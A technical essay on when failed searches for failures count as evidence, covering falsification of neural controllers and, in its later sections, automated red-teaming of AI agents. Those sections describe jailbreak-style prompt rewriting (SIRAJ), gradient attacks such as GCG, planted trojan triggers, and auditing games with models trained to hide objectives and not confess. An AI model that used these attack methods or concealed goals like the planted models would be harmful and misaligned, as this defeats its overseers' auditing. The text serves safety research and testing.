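| Evolution strategy, reward and novelty | 21.9% | 63.5% |
| MAP-Elites | 87–88% | 87–88% |
| Voronoi-Elites | 90–94% | 90–94% |

Voronoi-Elites has no fixed cells. When its collection is full, it removes the lower-reward agent of the two most similar. The ranges cover different ways of describing behaviour.

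The right-hand column matters most for falsification, because the search can stop as soon as it finds a failure. By that measure, adding novelty to the evolution strategy helped only slightly, and keeping a large, varied collection helped much more. The reward was also a poor guide to which method worked. Networks from the novelty-only strategy earned an average reward of 0.24, compared with 0.58 for SAC, yet they solved more mazes.

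These experiments looked for a network that succeeds, not for an input that makes a network fail. Mazouni and colleagues applied the same methods to the second problem. They allowed 5,000 tests per search and compared the number of distinct failures with the number that random testing found:

| Method | Spacecraft landing | Two-legged walker | Taxi on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | up to 206% more | 30% more | up to 12% more |
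| Novelty search | up to 152% more | 56% more | 23% fewer |
| MDPFuzz, a tool made for testing policies | about the same | 17% more | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites, which used both the reward and the variety of behaviour, beat random testing on all three systems. Novelty search was erratic. On the walker, it found up to 90 percent more failures than random testing when it used one description of behaviour, and about 20 percent fewer when it used another. Random testing also found failures in all of these policies, so the results show that quality-diversity search can find more failures, but they don't show that it can find a first failure in a policy where every other search has found none.

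The tester also has to decide which differences in behaviour matter. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) compares three ways of describing a policy's behaviour in a robot maze. When MAP-Elites grouped policies by the robot's final position, it solved the maze within 200,000 evaluations. It needed about 900,000 when it grouped them by average laser sensor readings, and it failed when it grouped them by the share of time the robot's bumpers touched a wall.

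Coiffard and colleagues also had a network learn the description from recordings of the robot's behaviour. With this method, the search solved the maze within 500,000 evaluations without anyone specifying that position mattered. A tester looking for an unknown failure could use such a method, since it is hard to say in advance which behaviour will lead to the failure. But ARCH-COMP allows 1,500 simulations, and even the fastest of these searches was allowed a million.

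## Whether guided search beats random testing

Comparing guided search with random testing shows whether the scores are any help, and nobody has to measure the landscape first. Suppose a system has M possible inputs, K of them cause a failure, and the scores carry no information about which ones. Any search that never repeats an input then needs, on average,

(M + 1) / (K + 1)

tests to find its first failure, whatever order it tries the inputs in. With 10,000 inputs and nine failures, that is about 1,000 tests, however sophisticated the search. A guided search that reliably needs fewer must be getting useful information from somewhere.

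A tie with random testing is harder to interpret, because the scores may be uninformative or the search may use them poorly. Guided search can also do worse than random testing if the scores lead it away from failures or if slow calculations use up its budget.

### Two replications

MDPFuzz (Pang et al., 2022) tests neural policies by fuzzing, which means running a program on many randomly altered inputs. It keeps a pool of starting situations, alters one slightly and runs the policy from there. If the policy fails, MDPFuzz records the failure. Otherwise, it adds the altered situation to the pool if the policy earned less reward than before or the run passed through unfamiliar states. The second rule, called coverage guidance, was the tool's main innovation. It counts a run as unfamiliar if a statistical model of all the states seen so far gives the run a low probability.

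Pang and colleagues reported that the tool found more failures with coverage guidance than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, tried to reproduce this and found serious bugs in the original code. In one of the four test problems, the program stored the situation at the end of each run instead of the one at the start, so it often altered situations in which the policy had already failed. The code for the version without coverage guidance was missing for three of the problems. For the fourth, that version was slowed by calculating coverage it didn't use. With the bugs fixed, the version without coverage guidance found more failures than the version with it on three of the four problems.

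They then rewrote the tool from scratch and ran it on seven problems, with 5,000 tests per search. The version without coverage guidance found at least as many failures on all seven. It found 175 percent more on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33 percent more in the driving simulator CARLA. Calculating coverage also more than doubled the running time on every problem except CARLA. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of settings and found none that justified the extra work.

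This is evidence against only one kind of guidance. Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven problems, so keeping the changes that lowered the reward did help.

The exception was a spacecraft-landing problem, where both versions only tied with random testing. The policy there failed on about 0.5 percent of inputs, which made it by far the hardest of the seven to test. Each input was two numbers describing the initial force on the spacecraft, so Mazouni and Gotlieb could map the failures by running four million evenly spaced inputs. The failures were clustered, which ought to favour a search that makes small changes. One possible reason the clustering didn't help is that MDPFuzz never puts a failing input back in the pool, so it doesn't then search around a failure it has found.

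*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. An earlier study had trained a reinforcement-learning agent to create dangerous situations for a self-driving system and reported that it beat random testing. When Giamattei and colleagues repeated the comparison and corrected a problem with how collisions were measured, the agent did no better than random testing.

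The researchers suspected that the original agent had only tied with random testing because of its reward, parts of which gave it useless or conflicting feedback, and its learning algorithm, which had to divide continuous quantities such as distance into a few coarse categories. After they changed both, the new agent beat random testing. The driving system therefore provided information that could guide a search.

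### Five fuzzers and a random baseline

Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They gave random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours each on three neural policies. One drives an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), one controls a two-legged robot on rough ground (BipedalWalker), and one drives a car in the CARLA simulator. To exclude impossible tests, they counted a failure only if a second, more reliable policy succeeded from the same starting situation.

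The fuzzers work in different ways:

- MDPFuzz is the updated version, which Kang and colleagues chose because of the replication.
- QDFuzz is the quality-diversity search of Mazouni and colleagues, which looks for failures that differ in behaviour.
- G-Model trains a generative model on normal tests and then adjusts it to produce unusual ones.
- CureFuzz favours situations that a small prediction network finds surprising.
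- SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it looks too much like previous ones.

The table shows the average number of distinct failures each method found, with the share of its tests that failed in brackets.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
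| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

Random testing came second on the first two problems and fourth on CARLA. Much of its success came from speed. On BipedalWalker, it ran about 445,000 tests in the time QDFuzz took to run 132,000, so it found more failures even though QDFuzz's tests were three times as likely to fail. If each simulation had been slow, QDFuzz would have been the better choice.

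Kang and colleagues also attribute MDPFuzz's first place largely to its speed. Speed explains its lead over the other fuzzers, but not over random testing, which ran more tests than MDPFuzz on all three problems. MDPFuzz beat random testing because its tests were 1.4 to 2.3 times as likely to fail, so guidance provided some information, though not much. The CARLA ranking is also uncertain, because the number of failures MDPFuzz found there had a standard deviation of 55 percent of the average across its five runs.

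MDPFuzz also found less varied failures. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA failures by how the car behaved, those from MDPFuzz fell into two groups and those from random testing into about six. The methods also rarely found failures from the same starting situations. A developer who tested only with MDPFuzz would find the most crashes but might miss whole categories of them.

A more basic limitation is that all three policies fail fairly often. Even the most reliable, the MountainCar policy, fails on 1.1 percent of random inputs, so 300 random tests have a 96 percent chance of including at least one failure. The study measures how quickly a search finds additional failures, but someone interpreting a null result needs to know whether the search would have found even one.

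There is some evidence on rarer failures. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor sped up the search for a humanoid's falls far more than any of these fuzzers improved on random testing. STARLA, which Zolfagharian and colleagues published in 2023, also learns to predict which runs will fail and uses the predictions to guide an evolutionary search. They reported that it found significantly more faults than random testing on two standard control problems. Kang and colleagues did not include STARLA in their comparison.

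### When random testing finds nothing

The ARCH-COMP competition measures whether a search finds a violation. Khandait and colleagues report ten runs of each tool on each requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per run, and include random testing as a baseline for many requirements.

The random-testing results for the fixed input format cover 20 requirements on hand-designed systems. Random testing found a violation in all ten runs for 14 requirements, in six runs for two more, and in no runs for the other four. The table shows how guided tools did on those four.

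| Requirement | Random testing | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ConBO-LS | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: stay below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Fuel control: recover after a sudden throttle change | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Fuel control: stay accurate in power mode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Five cars: the last two must keep returning to a safe gap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

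ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the system, ATheNA uses simulated annealing with partly hand-written scores, and ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation. For each of the four requirements, at least one guided search succeeded in eight or more runs out of ten, while random testing never succeeded. The gain from guidance can therefore be much larger than Kang and colleagues' results suggest, but only with the right tool. For the third requirement, three quite different guided searches did no better than random testing.

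Guided search can also do worse than random testing. One requirement sets limits on how many times a pacemaker fires in ten seconds. Random testing found a violation in six of its ten runs, while ForeSee, which succeeded on most of the other requirements, found none. This may be because the pulse count is a whole number, so many changes to the input leave the score the same.

### Neural controllers in the same competition

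Two of the competition's systems, the steam condenser and the magnet held above an electromagnet, have neural controllers. The magnet has three requirements. The standard one is that it settles close to its new height after each change. The second allows a larger error and is therefore harder to violate. The third describes in more detail how the magnet should move.

The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten with the fixed input format. The average number of simulations in those runs is in brackets.

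| Tool | Magnet, standard | Magnet, larger error allowed | Magnet, detailed | Condenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10 (277) | no entry | 8 (457) | no entry |
| ARIsTEO | 10 (129) | 4 (358) | 10 (142) | 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 (53) | 1 (305) | 10 (228) | 0 |
| ForeSee | 10 (127) | 5 (809) | 0 | 0 |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (76) | 0 | 10 (144) | 0 |
| GLLMPro | 10 (158) | 10 (170) | no entry | no entry |

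On the standard requirement, every guided tool was about two to five times as fast as random testing, but random testing succeeded every time. On the detailed requirement, random testing succeeded in eight runs, while ForeSee never did. Random testing failed on four requirements, all for hand-designed systems, so these results don't suggest that neural controllers are especially hard to test at random. But the competition has no random-testing results for the two requirements that were hardest for guided tools, both of which involve a neural controller.

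*ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025) explains that nobody ran random testing with the free input format on the condenser, the fighter aircraft or the two harder magnet requirements. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) reuses the competition's figures but lists random testing as having failed in all ten runs on each of them. Three of these four entries are for neural controllers, so a reader could wrongly conclude that random testing had been tried on them and found nothing.

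The competition also has five synthetic systems, each a recurrent neural network. A program called FalBenchGen creates them by training a network on examples of inputs and outputs that fit a chosen formula. In principle, this lets the designers plant a violation, which would give testers a search problem with a known answer, something they rarely have.

In 2025, the four tools that tried most of these systems had very uneven results:

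| System | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | FlexiFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| SB3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| SB4 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| SB5 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

No tool found a violation in the remaining system, SB2, in 2025 or 2026. FlexiFal's three successes on SB1 took 7,000 simulations on average, so a search that stopped at the usual 1,500 would probably have found no violation.

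ATheNA's results are surprising because its scores are partly hand-written, and nobody can work out a recurrent network's rules by inspecting it. But the hand-written scores for these systems were simple. The one for SB5 favored keeping the input high for 12 seconds and then low for six. Engineers can apparently work out a useful score for some networks by studying how they respond, even without understanding what happens inside. None of the five systems has random-testing results, so it isn't clear how much the guidance contributed.

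### Following the gradient through the loop

Some searches use information that an ordinary robustness score doesn't provide. The gradient method that Yaghoubi and Fainekos used on the condenser starts with a normal run and finds the moment t* when that run came closest to a violation. It also finds z*, the nearest point at which the requirement would be about to fail. It then changes the input to try to move the system's state at that moment, x(t*), towards z*.

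To do this, the method uses a linear approximation of the whole loop, including the network, at points along the run:

rate of change of x ≈ A·x + B·w

Here w is the input, and the matrices A and B come from the modelling software. The method then works backwards in time from t* to calculate λ, which measures how much a small change in the state at each earlier moment would affect the final distance:

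λ(t*) = x(t*) − z*

rate of change of λ = −Aᵀ·λ

The input at each moment should then move in the direction −Bᵀ·λ, so one simulation and one backward calculation give a direction for the entire signal. A search that had only the score would need to change each part of the signal separately to find this direction.

The gradient method found no violations by itself. Starting from three different constant steam flows, it lowered the score from between 0.17 and 0.24 to about 0.0003 or less, but never below zero. Yaghoubi and Fainekos found violations only when they combined it with random testing or simulated annealing, both of which had failed on their own. Random testing switched to the gradient method after 50 tests in a row without improvement, and simulated annealing switched after 30.

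The gradient may not fully explain why the gradient-based search found violations. That search could also adjust the steam flow at every moment, whereas testing tools usually build a signal from a limited number of values and fill in the rest. The first two searches may have missed the violations partly because they could not generate the kind of signal that causes them. When a search finds no violations, that result applies only to the inputs it can generate.

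The method is also limited to networks whose output changes smoothly, which rules out some common designs, and to simulators that can supply the linear approximations.

### Searching a cheaper copy

Neural controllers are slow to simulate, so Synthify, a tool by Shi, Yang and colleagues, first builds a short program of one or a few linear control rules that imitates the network. It then uses simulated annealing to search for violations, running this faster copy in place of the network. If a requirement has several parts, Synthify works on one at a time and prioritises those that look most promising, which also reduces the masking problem.

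On eight systems, Synthify's success rate was on average 83.5 percent higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool, with the same number of attempts. If that figure compares the two tools' average success rates, PSY-TaLiRo must have failed at least 45 percent of the time, because Synthify's rate can't exceed 100 percent. These systems had violations, so PSY-TaLiRo's failure to find one would have been weak evidence of safety.

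A copy made of a few linear rules may reproduce what a network does in normal conditions but leave out a strange reaction to one rare combination of inputs. If that reaction causes a failure, the copy can mislead the search. Synthify should therefore be best at finding failures that a simpler controller would share, which may not include the ones that worry people most about neural networks.

FReaK, which competed in ARCH-COMP in 2025, models the whole system instead of just the controller. It fits a linear model to transformed measurements from a few simulations and calculates which states the model could reach. An optimiser then finds the path through those states with the lowest robustness score. FReaK tries the corresponding input on the real system, and if there is no violation, it adds the new run to its data and refits the model.

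FReaK performed best among the 2025 entrants on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues later compared, including all four for neural controllers. On the standard magnet requirement, it needed two simulations on average, compared with 39 for random testing. This is strong evidence that a search can get plenty of useful information from at least some neural controllers. FReaK wasn't designed for neural controllers, so testers may not need a specialised method.

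### Looking inside the network, or planning the whole scene

*FalsifAI* (2022), by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, also uses coverage, but measures it over the network's neurons. It records which neurons become active during a run, how long they stay active and how their activity changes. It then uses inputs that produce new patterns as starting points for an ordinary search that lowers the robustness score. In more than 12,000 runs on 18 networks, this method outperformed two existing falsification methods.

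The result seems to conflict with the MDPFuzz replication, in which coverage was useless or harmful. However, MDPFuzz measures only the states a policy visits, while FalsifAI measures activity inside the network. FalsifAI also uses coverage only to choose where to start, and the robustness score guides the rest of the search. Still, coverage looked useful in the original MDPFuzz experiments too, so FalsifAI is worth replicating independently.

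Elimelech and colleagues' method, meta-planning, is for cases where the tester designs a whole scene. It treats the car, its controller and the uncertain parts of the scene as one system and plans a path for that system to a violation. The tester can therefore use motion-planning algorithms from robotics, which grow a tree of possible states into unexplored areas. When the researchers tested a neural controller that steers a car around obstacles, meta-planning did better than the alternatives they tried.

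The tree helps with failures that require several steps. An obstacle may have to push the car to one side before a second obstacle can trap it, and the first step may barely change the score. A search that scores only complete runs could discard that first step, while the tree keeps it as a starting point for further search.

### Language models as proposers

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how well a language model can replace the optimiser. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, gives the model the requirement and the names and ranges of the inputs, then prompts it for one test at a time. After each simulation, the model gets the score, a summary of the outputs and the moment that determined the score.

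Limited to 100 simulations, the tool ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six of them, its first test caused a violation in all ten runs. A numerical optimiser could do that only by luck, because it has no scores to work from before its first test.

The names of the inputs and outputs mattered. In an experiment with a smaller model, the researchers first hid the requirement and the names, so the model saw only numbered inputs and scores. It needed about 25 simulations to make the car with the automatic transmission exceed its speed limit, and did not succeed in one of ten runs. When it could see that the inputs were "throttle" and "brake" and the output was "speed", it needed 1.4 simulations on average and succeeded in every run.

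On neural controllers, the results were mixed:

| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier, at most 100 simulations | FReaK, at most 1,500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet, standard | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Magnet, larger error allowed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Magnet, detailed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Steam condenser | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

On the standard magnet requirement, the language model did much worse than random testing, which also found a violation in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average. Knowing that a magnet should follow a reference height does little to help predict which sequence of heights will make a particular network fail. Everyday knowledge did not explain the success on the detailed requirement either, because the smaller model also solved it on the first attempt without any names.

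The difficulty also arises in systems without neural networks. The strongest version of LLM-Falsifier never found violations of two of the transmission's gear requirements, for which the score stays at fixed values such as 0.5. Random testing, with its larger budget, occasionally found violations.

GLLMPro, the language-model tool in the 2026 competition, found a violation of the magnet requirement with the larger error in all ten runs. It used a different model and input format from LLM-Falsifier, but the simulation budget probably mattered too. Half of GLLMPro's runs needed about 160 simulations or more, so many would have found no violation with a limit of 100.

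Counting only simulations also makes language models look more efficient than they are, because it ignores the time the models themselves take to run. For the transmission, the strongest version of LLM-Falsifier took about 82 seconds per test. A faster optimiser could have used most of that time to run more simulations. Language models make more sense when a single simulation takes minutes or hours.

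### Null results that a different search overturned

The condenser shows how much the outcome can depend on which tools take part. In 2026, the five guided tools failed on it with the free input format, in ten runs each. The same five had also failed in 2025, but that year FReaK found a violation in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not enter in 2026.

If every tool has the same weakness on a system, such as a poor choice of input signals or too much reliance on the robustness score, fifty failed runs by five tools are weaker evidence than they seem, and adding more such tools doesn't help much. For the 12 networks in which Song and colleagues' searches never found a failure, a few dozen simulations with FReaK or a gradient method could therefore be more informative than thousands more with the original four searches.

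The new methods' successes don't show that those 12 networks have hidden failures. Developers usually demonstrate a new search method on systems where it finds failures, so published gains are weak evidence about how often an earlier null result was correct. To estimate how often, testers would need to run the new searches on a large set of controllers that had passed the old ones, and report every controller that passed again.

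## Automated red-teaming of AI agents as a search problem

Automated red-teaming of an AI agent uses the same loop as falsification, but the input is mostly text and the score is usually a judge's opinion. Null results are easier to study in language models in one way, because researchers can plant a failure in a model and count how often a search finds it. Only a few control benchmarks allow this.

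### Text, rewrites and judges

The search space is everything the tester may write. For a chatbot, that is the user's message. For an agent with tools, it also includes what the tools return, such as an email or the text of a web page, and sometimes the whole simulated environment. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of even 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Uniform random testing, the usual baseline for controllers, therefore has no obvious counterpart.

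A tester can define neighbouring texts mainly by swapping a single token or by having a language model rewrite the text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, so single-token swaps can produce a rugged landscape. With rewriting, the neighbours are whatever the rewriting model tends to write. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, note that language models write a narrower range of prompts than a search with access to the target's weights can produce. A rewriting model therefore limits a search much as a fixed input format does in control testing.

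Red-teaming toolkits offer many choices of both neighbourhood rule and score. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a toolkit from the company Dreadnode with more than 450 ways to transform a prompt and more than 130 ways to score the result. Applying two transforms in a row gives over 200,000 ways to alter a single prompt, and changing the scorer changes the search landscape even when the agent stays the same. If a search with such a toolkit finds no failures, that result applies only to the combinations of transforms and scorers it tried.

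### Flat scores, unreliable judges and chance

If the judge labels replies only as "harmful" or "harmless", every refusal gets the same score, so the score doesn't show which refused prompts are closer to success. Straznickas and colleagues found the success signal too uninformative to optimise directly. Changing one word could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, while other changes might bring the prompt closer to success without altering the reply.

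Testers who can see the model's probabilities often score an attempt by how likely the reply is to begin with a chosen phrase, such as an agreement to help. This score can change even while the model keeps refusing. It can also be misleading, as with Llama-2, a safety-trained model that often agreed to a request, and sometimes began the task, before refusing.

The way the tester combines the probabilities matters too. Suppose the chosen phrase has three tokens and the model always picks the most likely next token:

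| Prompt | Probability of each target token | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.166 | 0.55 |

The usual score, based on the product, ranks A above B. But only B is certain to work, because each of its target tokens is more likely than all the alternatives combined. With A, the model will probably produce a different third token. Straznickas and colleagues report that their search improved greatly when they switched to a score that gives most weight to the least likely target token, much as a robustness score depends on the worst moment of a run.

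Judges also make mistakes. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a particular toxic word. In a few cases, the model used the word and then took it back or said it was joking. Language models are more flexible judges, but Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial inputs can fool them too, and therefore checked their own successful attacks by hand.

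A search makes false alarms worse because it looks for whatever the judge scores highly. Even without that effect, a judge that wrongly flags 2 percent of safe runs will produce about 200 false alarms in 10,000 runs, which may contain only one real failure. Someone can read those 200 transcripts, but nobody may ever look at a failure that the judge misses. Missed failures are therefore the greater danger when a search reports no real failures.

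Many language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent might refuse a request nine times and carry it out the tenth. This makes the score for any single run noisy. By the usual statistical standards, a tester needs about 200 runs of each prompt to distinguish one that works 10 percent of the time from one that works 20 percent. A search that runs each prompt once will often discard the better one.

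### SIRAJ, step by step

Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, built a red-teaming system that needs no access to the agent's weights. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads a description of the agent's tools and a category of harm, such as leaking private information, and lists six specific harmful outcomes.
2. For each outcome, it writes five tests. Each contains a user's instruction, the contents of the simulated environment and the sequence of tool calls that would cause the harm. GPT-5 sees the tests it has already written for that outcome and has to make the next one different.
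3. The agent runs the test, and another model, GPT-4.1, judges whether it did something harmful.
4. If it did not, a red-teaming model reads the transcript, works out why the attempt failed, chooses from a list of general strategies such as adding urgency or context, and rewrites the test. It has to keep the intended harm and the sequence of tool calls the same.
5. The agent runs the new version. The loop stops when the judge reports a success or after three rewrites.

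The second step makes the tests more varied, as a diversity search would. Each batch of 30 tests contained an average of 28.4 different tool sequences, compared with 15.6 when GPT-5 wrote all 30 independently without first listing outcomes.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much feedback helped. The table shows the share of initially unsuccessful tests that succeeded within three rewrites by the language model DeepSeek-R1.

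| What the rewriter saw | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original test | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| Its earlier attempts and the fact that they failed | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| What the agent did in those attempts as well | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

The first row is closest to unguided search. Seeing the transcripts raised the success rate by 6.5 to 18.2 percentage points, although every failed attempt had the same score. A numerical optimiser would have learned almost nothing from those failures, but a language model can read the agent's reason for refusing and respond to it. Flat scores may therefore be less of an obstacle here than in control testing.

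They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on successful rewrites and rewarded it for further successes. With three rewrites allowed both before and after training, its success rate rose from 25.9 to 49.7 percent against GPT-5-mini, from 25.5 to 54.3 percent against GPT-5 and from 36.8 to 64.3 percent against o4-mini. The trained model therefore succeeded on at least 32 to 44 percent of the tests that had produced a null result with the untrained one, depending on the target.

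However, these agents failed often. The overall success rate against GPT-5-mini, 74.7 percent, implies that about half the original tests caused harm before any rewriting. The results show how quickly a search finds more failures, not whether it would find a single rare one, as with the fuzzers that Kang and colleagues compared. The agents also ran at their lowest reasoning setting, which may have made them easier to attack. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 94 of 100 transcripts, which is good enough for comparing methods but doesn't show how reliably it would spot an unusual failure.

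Zhou and colleagues also found that the success rate against GPT-5 kept rising when they allowed more than three rewrites, so a longer search would have found failures in some of the tests where three rewrites found none.

### Failures that brute force had already found

Carlini and colleagues tried to make chatbots produce toxic text by adding up to 30 tokens to a conversation, using two established text optimisers, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA succeeded in up to 84 percent of attempts on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but in at most 8 percent on the safety-trained Vicuna. The low rate could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the optimisers were too weak, the same question Song and colleagues faced with controllers.

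The researchers built problems with known solutions. They placed up to a million short strings in front of a piece of text and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is nearly always "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make the model produce a closing bracket instead. They chose tokens with a probability of about one in a million and ran each optimiser to find any string that produced them. In some runs, they also gave the optimisers more tokens than the original solution needed.

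| Tokens available to the search | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100 percent only because the researchers used it to choose the problems. On a new target of the same rarity, it would need about a million tries. ARCA missed nearly nine out of ten solutions that were known to exist, so its failure against Vicuna was very weak evidence that Vicuna was safe. The test used harmless target tokens and a small model, GPT-2, but Carlini and colleagues reasoned that an optimiser that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better on a harder target.

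They also attacked models that accept images. Pixel values are close to continuous, so a search can follow gradients through them, and it succeeded every time on all four models. This suggested that safety training had not removed the failures and that text was harder to search. They conjectured that a better text optimiser would also succeed. Zou and colleagues confirmed this, also in 2023, as Dheekonda and colleagues describe. They used gradients to find strings that made safety-trained models produce harmful text, and the same strings often worked on other models.

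### Planted triggers

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted 1,000 secret triggers in a language model. Each trigger made the model produce one of 100 malicious strings, with ten triggers per string. Contestants received the model's weights, all 100 strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores, each between 0 and 1. The first measures how closely the model's output matched the malicious string when the model was given the contestant's trigger. The second, recall, measures how closely the contestant's triggers matched the planted ones.

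| Method | Produced the malicious string | Recall of planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Zou and colleagues developed GCG, a gradient-based optimiser. The winning team kept GCG's basic method but improved the search, and the first score rose from 0.068 to 0.987. Straznickas and colleagues, who won one of the tracks, cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17, which they credit to a better way of scoring each attempt and to tuning the settings. A tester who tried only standard GCG might have concluded that the model would hardly ever produce the malicious strings.

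Random sentences similar to the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. No contestant did meaningfully better, so in effect nobody found the planted triggers. The winning searches found other inputs that produced the same strings.

Straznickas and colleagues found one reason for this when they started GCG from the planted triggers themselves. GCG stayed at only about a third of the triggers. From the rest, it moved to nearby text that made the malicious string even more likely, so a search that happened to reach a planted trigger would usually have moved away from it. In an earlier practice version of the model, GCG stayed at only 5.5 percent of the triggers.

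The same search can therefore almost always find some input that produces this string but almost never find the input the attacker will use. If developers fix only the inputs they find, the planted triggers may survive.

The contestants also had information that a real tester would lack. They knew which malicious strings to look for, and some of them exploited the known triggers. The search for one string was much faster when it started from a trigger for an unrelated string, and sometimes took only one to three steps. The humanoid's earlier falls similarly helped to find new failures in Uesato and colleagues' study.

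Progress since then has been limited. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same gap between producing the strings and recovering the triggers, and suggests, but does not test, that the gap grows with model size. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that models are growing faster than defences can develop, which makes planted triggers harder to detect in the largest models. It also says that detectors tend to overfit to the examples used to build them.

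### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues organised in 2025, the model was trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four human teams identified the objective.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, researchers gave the same game to AI auditors, which could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. A single auditor found the objective in 13 percent of runs. It often settled on an early hypothesis and stopped considering others. When the researchers ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Four independent runs would give about the same figure if someone could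 always recognise a correct answer among them, so the auditors probably shared blind spots, or the pooling step sometimes discarded the right answer.

A second kind of auditor held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. Each audit was repeated 16 times, and a run counted as successful if any of the ten guesses was right.

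| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model's prompts for continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model's prompts for writing the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| A second model's choices of opening words for the replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

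The last two tools made the auditor worse on average. The altered models often reported misbehaviour they didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads. The Petri transcripts helped it find one behaviour, agreeing with users who were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But for a strong concern about animal welfare, the count fell from 60 to 37. More information can make an auditor less likely to find a behaviour if it draws the search away from approaches that would have worked.

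A behaviour planted in one model shows how isolated a failure can be. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, because rewording a question doesn't gradually lead to that claim. But when the auditor had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

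The auditor's success also depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. They taught it to each model through either documents describing it or example conversations, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The success rate, averaged over the auditor's tools, was 51.3 percent for models trained on documents with the weaker method and 22.2 percent for those trained on conversations with the stronger one. On the harder models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which models best resemble future systems with failures that nobody planted.

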